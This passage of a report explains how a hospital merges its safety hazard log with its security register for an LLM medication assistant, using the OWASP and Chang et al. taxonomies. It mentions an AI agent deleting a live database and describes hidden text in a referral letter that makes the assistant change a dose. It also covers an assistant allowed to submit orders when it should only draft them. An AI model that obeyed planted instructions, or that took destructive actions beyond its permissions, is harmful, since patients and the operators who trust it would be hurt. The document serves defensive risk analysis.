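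Chang and colleagues connect the two parts through combined cases, such as an attacker using prompt injection to make a model produce hate speech. They recommend testing whether various ways of getting round a model's restrictions can produce each type of harmful content. In the hospital example, the doctored letter would go under goal hijacking in the first part, and the resulting wrong dose under misinformation in the second. The invented dose would appear only in the second part. This division is very similar to OWASP's rule for separating injection from misinformation.

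The framework also handles overlap by filing each technique under one main objective, even if it serves several. Prompt injection that spreads between agents, for example, comes under goal hijacking but can also help an attacker steal data or gain privileges. A log can likewise give each entry one main place and link it to the others where it applies.

But the safety part of the framework is about content, and many of the accidents in this field are actions. When Replit's agent deleted a live database, there was no attacker and the deletion was not harmful text, so it fits neither the security part nor the safety part very well. The hospital would have similar difficulty classifying the assistant's unneeded permission, which can cause damage with or without an attacker but appears in the framework mainly as something for attackers to exploit.

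Chang and colleagues rate their own framework as the only one that covers all seven areas they compare. They give OWASP a "no" for content safety, which is hard to reconcile with OWASP's entry on misinformation. Their taxonomy could still be a useful source of headings, but a hazard log needs to describe dangerous states of a particular system, and the people who know that system have to identify them.

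### How to merge two entries

There is little published guidance on sharing a log between safety and security or on merging its duplicates. SISWG's *Security Informed Safety* (2025), guidance published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, notes that there is little advice even on the broader task of structuring a joint safety and security argument. The procedure below is a synthesis, and several of its rules extend the Ministry's guidance on hazard logs to security registers.

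| Step | What the team does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States the entry as trigger, failure mode, enabling condition, hazard and harm | Synthesis; the Ministry asks for well-defined hazards but not for these five parts |
| 2 | Searches both records for related entries | The Ministry's cross-check, extended to the register |
| 3 | Decides whether the entries are the same, overlapping or distinct | Synthesis |
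| 4 | Keeps one main record and names its owner | Synthesis; the Ministry asks for a single log and an owner for each control |
| 5 | Links the other entries and keeps their catalogue identifiers | The Ministry's many-to-many links; keeping the identifiers is an addition |
| 6 | Rates the risk again | Synthesis, using the rules for fault trees |
| 7 | Records the reason and closes the duplicate without deleting it | The Ministry's rule for closing hazards |

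Some of the five parts may be empty in the first step. An entry with no trigger is probably an enabling condition or a weak safeguard. An entry with a trigger but no hazard may be a copy of a catalogue heading that nobody has applied to the system yet. The team should send that entry back to its author instead of guessing what it means.

The search comes earlier here than in the Ministry's process, where the cross-check follows the risk evaluation and the choice of owners. By that stage, a duplicate would already have its own rating and owner, which are awkward to remove. Searching by hazard works better than searching by title. The team can list everything in either record that could lead to a wrong dose and compare the entries.

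For the third step, the team can use the four questions about trigger, weakness, affected component and fix. Overlapping entries need the most care. If the register's misinformation row covers every false statement the assistant could make, the team should move the part about doses to the main record, leave the rest of the row open, and link the row to the record.

The owner in the fourth step only keeps the entry accurate and makes sure that both teams hear about changes. The people responsible for each control keep their responsibilities, so the step is consistent with the Ministry's view that a hazard has no single owner.

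The old identifiers matter because other documents use them. An auditor may want to see what the hospital did about each item on OWASP's list, and the minutes of an old meeting may refer to a row by its number.

When the team rates the risk again, it should count each cause and each safeguard once. It should also check whether a safeguard added for one reason creates a different kind of problem, as the account lock could. If the two original ratings differed, the team should find out why before choosing between them.

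The last step needs a small addition to the Ministry's rules. The Ministry has people mark a closed hazard as "out of scope" or "not considered credible" and give the justification. A duplicate is both in scope and credible, so it needs a third label, such as "merged into C1", that lets readers find the remaining entry. Because the closed entry stays in the log, the team can separate the two again if the merger turns out to be a mistake.

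### The hospital's records after merging

The hospital starts with six entries, three in the hazard log (H1, C1 and C2) and three in the security register (R1, R2 and R3). After merging, it has five:

| Reference | Type | Description | Replaces | Catalogue identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Hazard | Wrong dose in an active medication order | H1 | None |
| C1 | Accidental cause | The model invents a dose and presents it as correct | C1 and R1 | LLM07:2026 |
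| C3 | Deliberate cause | Hidden text in a referral letter makes the assistant change the dose | R3 | LLM01:2026; AML.T0051.001 |
| E1 | Enabling condition | The assistant can submit orders, though it should only draft them | R2 | LLM03:2026 |
| S1 | Safeguard | A pharmacist reviews each order; this fails if the pharmacist approves it without checking | C2 | LLM09 in the 2023 list (overreliance) |

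The merge removed only one entry, because only C1 and R1 were true duplicates. The new description of C1 drops the phrase "not in the patient's record" so that nobody takes it to cover a planted dose. The journal should record the old wording and the reason for the change.

C3 is linked to H1, which adds the missing attack to the hazard log. E1 is linked to both C1 and C3. Treating E1 as a third cause with its own annual rate would count the same wrong orders twice.

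C2 described a failed safeguard rather than a cause, so it is now part of S1, the safeguard between the hazard and the harm. S1 is linked to both causes, with a separate miss rate for each, because a convincing letter may also mislead the pharmacist. If the register had a separate row for "human-in-the-loop approval", that row would also link to S1, so the review would count only once.

The hospital should not reuse the number C2, or an old report that mentions it would appear to be about something else. If it keeps two logs, R1 can stay in the register as a link to C1 with no rating of its own.

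The chief pharmacist could own C1 and S1, the head of IT security C3, and the IT department E1. Removing the permission would then be a single job for one department, and the result would appear under both causes. With the permission removed, a clinician would have to submit each draft, so the hospital would add the clinician's check as a new safeguard and rate both causes again.

Merging won't add a cause that neither team wrote down. For example, the assistant could mistake pounds for kilograms, which neither record mentions. This doesn't belong in C1, which covers doses with no basis, because the dose would be calculated from a real weight. Someone filling in the trigger for C1 might well notice the gap and add the misread weight as C4.

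### Why accidental and deliberate causes stay separate

C1 and C3 can go in the same log and link to the same fix, but each needs its own entry. Someone who prefers STPA-Sec could reasonably ask why, since removing one permission helps with both, and Braband even suggests that a project could treat threats as a particular kind of hazard as far as the process is concerned. The main reason for separate entries is that an attacker, unlike a mistake, can react to the fix.

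Suppose the right dose for a patient is 5 mg, and the hospital's software refuses anything above 10 mg. If four out of five doses that the model invents are above 10 mg, the limit stops 80% of them. An attacker who knows the limit can ask for 9 mg every time, and the limit stops none of these orders. With 0.3 invented and 0.1 injected doses a year, as in the earlier example, 0.16 wrong orders a year would get through (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1). A merged entry that applied the 80% success rate to all 0.4 doses would give 0.08, half the true figure. The team could easily make this mistake if it tested the limit only on doses that the model had invented.

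The two causes also call for different responses. If the model invented a dose, the hospital would check the model's version and look for similar errors in other drafts. If the error came from a doctored letter, the hospital would keep the letter as evidence, find out who sent it, and search for other letters from the same source. Staff who followed the first procedure after an attack might correct the order and throw away the evidence.

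Separate entries also protect a fix from being undone when only one of the causes it addresses has been resolved. A year after removing the permission, the hospital might get a better model that hardly ever invents a dose, and a manager could then propose letting the assistant submit routine orders again. This would look safe if the log listed only invented doses. With C3 still open and linked to E1, the manager would see that the hospital also removed the permission because of doctored letters, and that a more accurate model may be just as likely to act on them.

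If nobody knows yet whether a wrong order was an accident or an attack, the team should link the incident to both causes and mark it "unknown". Filing it under C1 because accidents seem more likely would make attacks look rarer than they are, and the hospital would have less reason to look for them.
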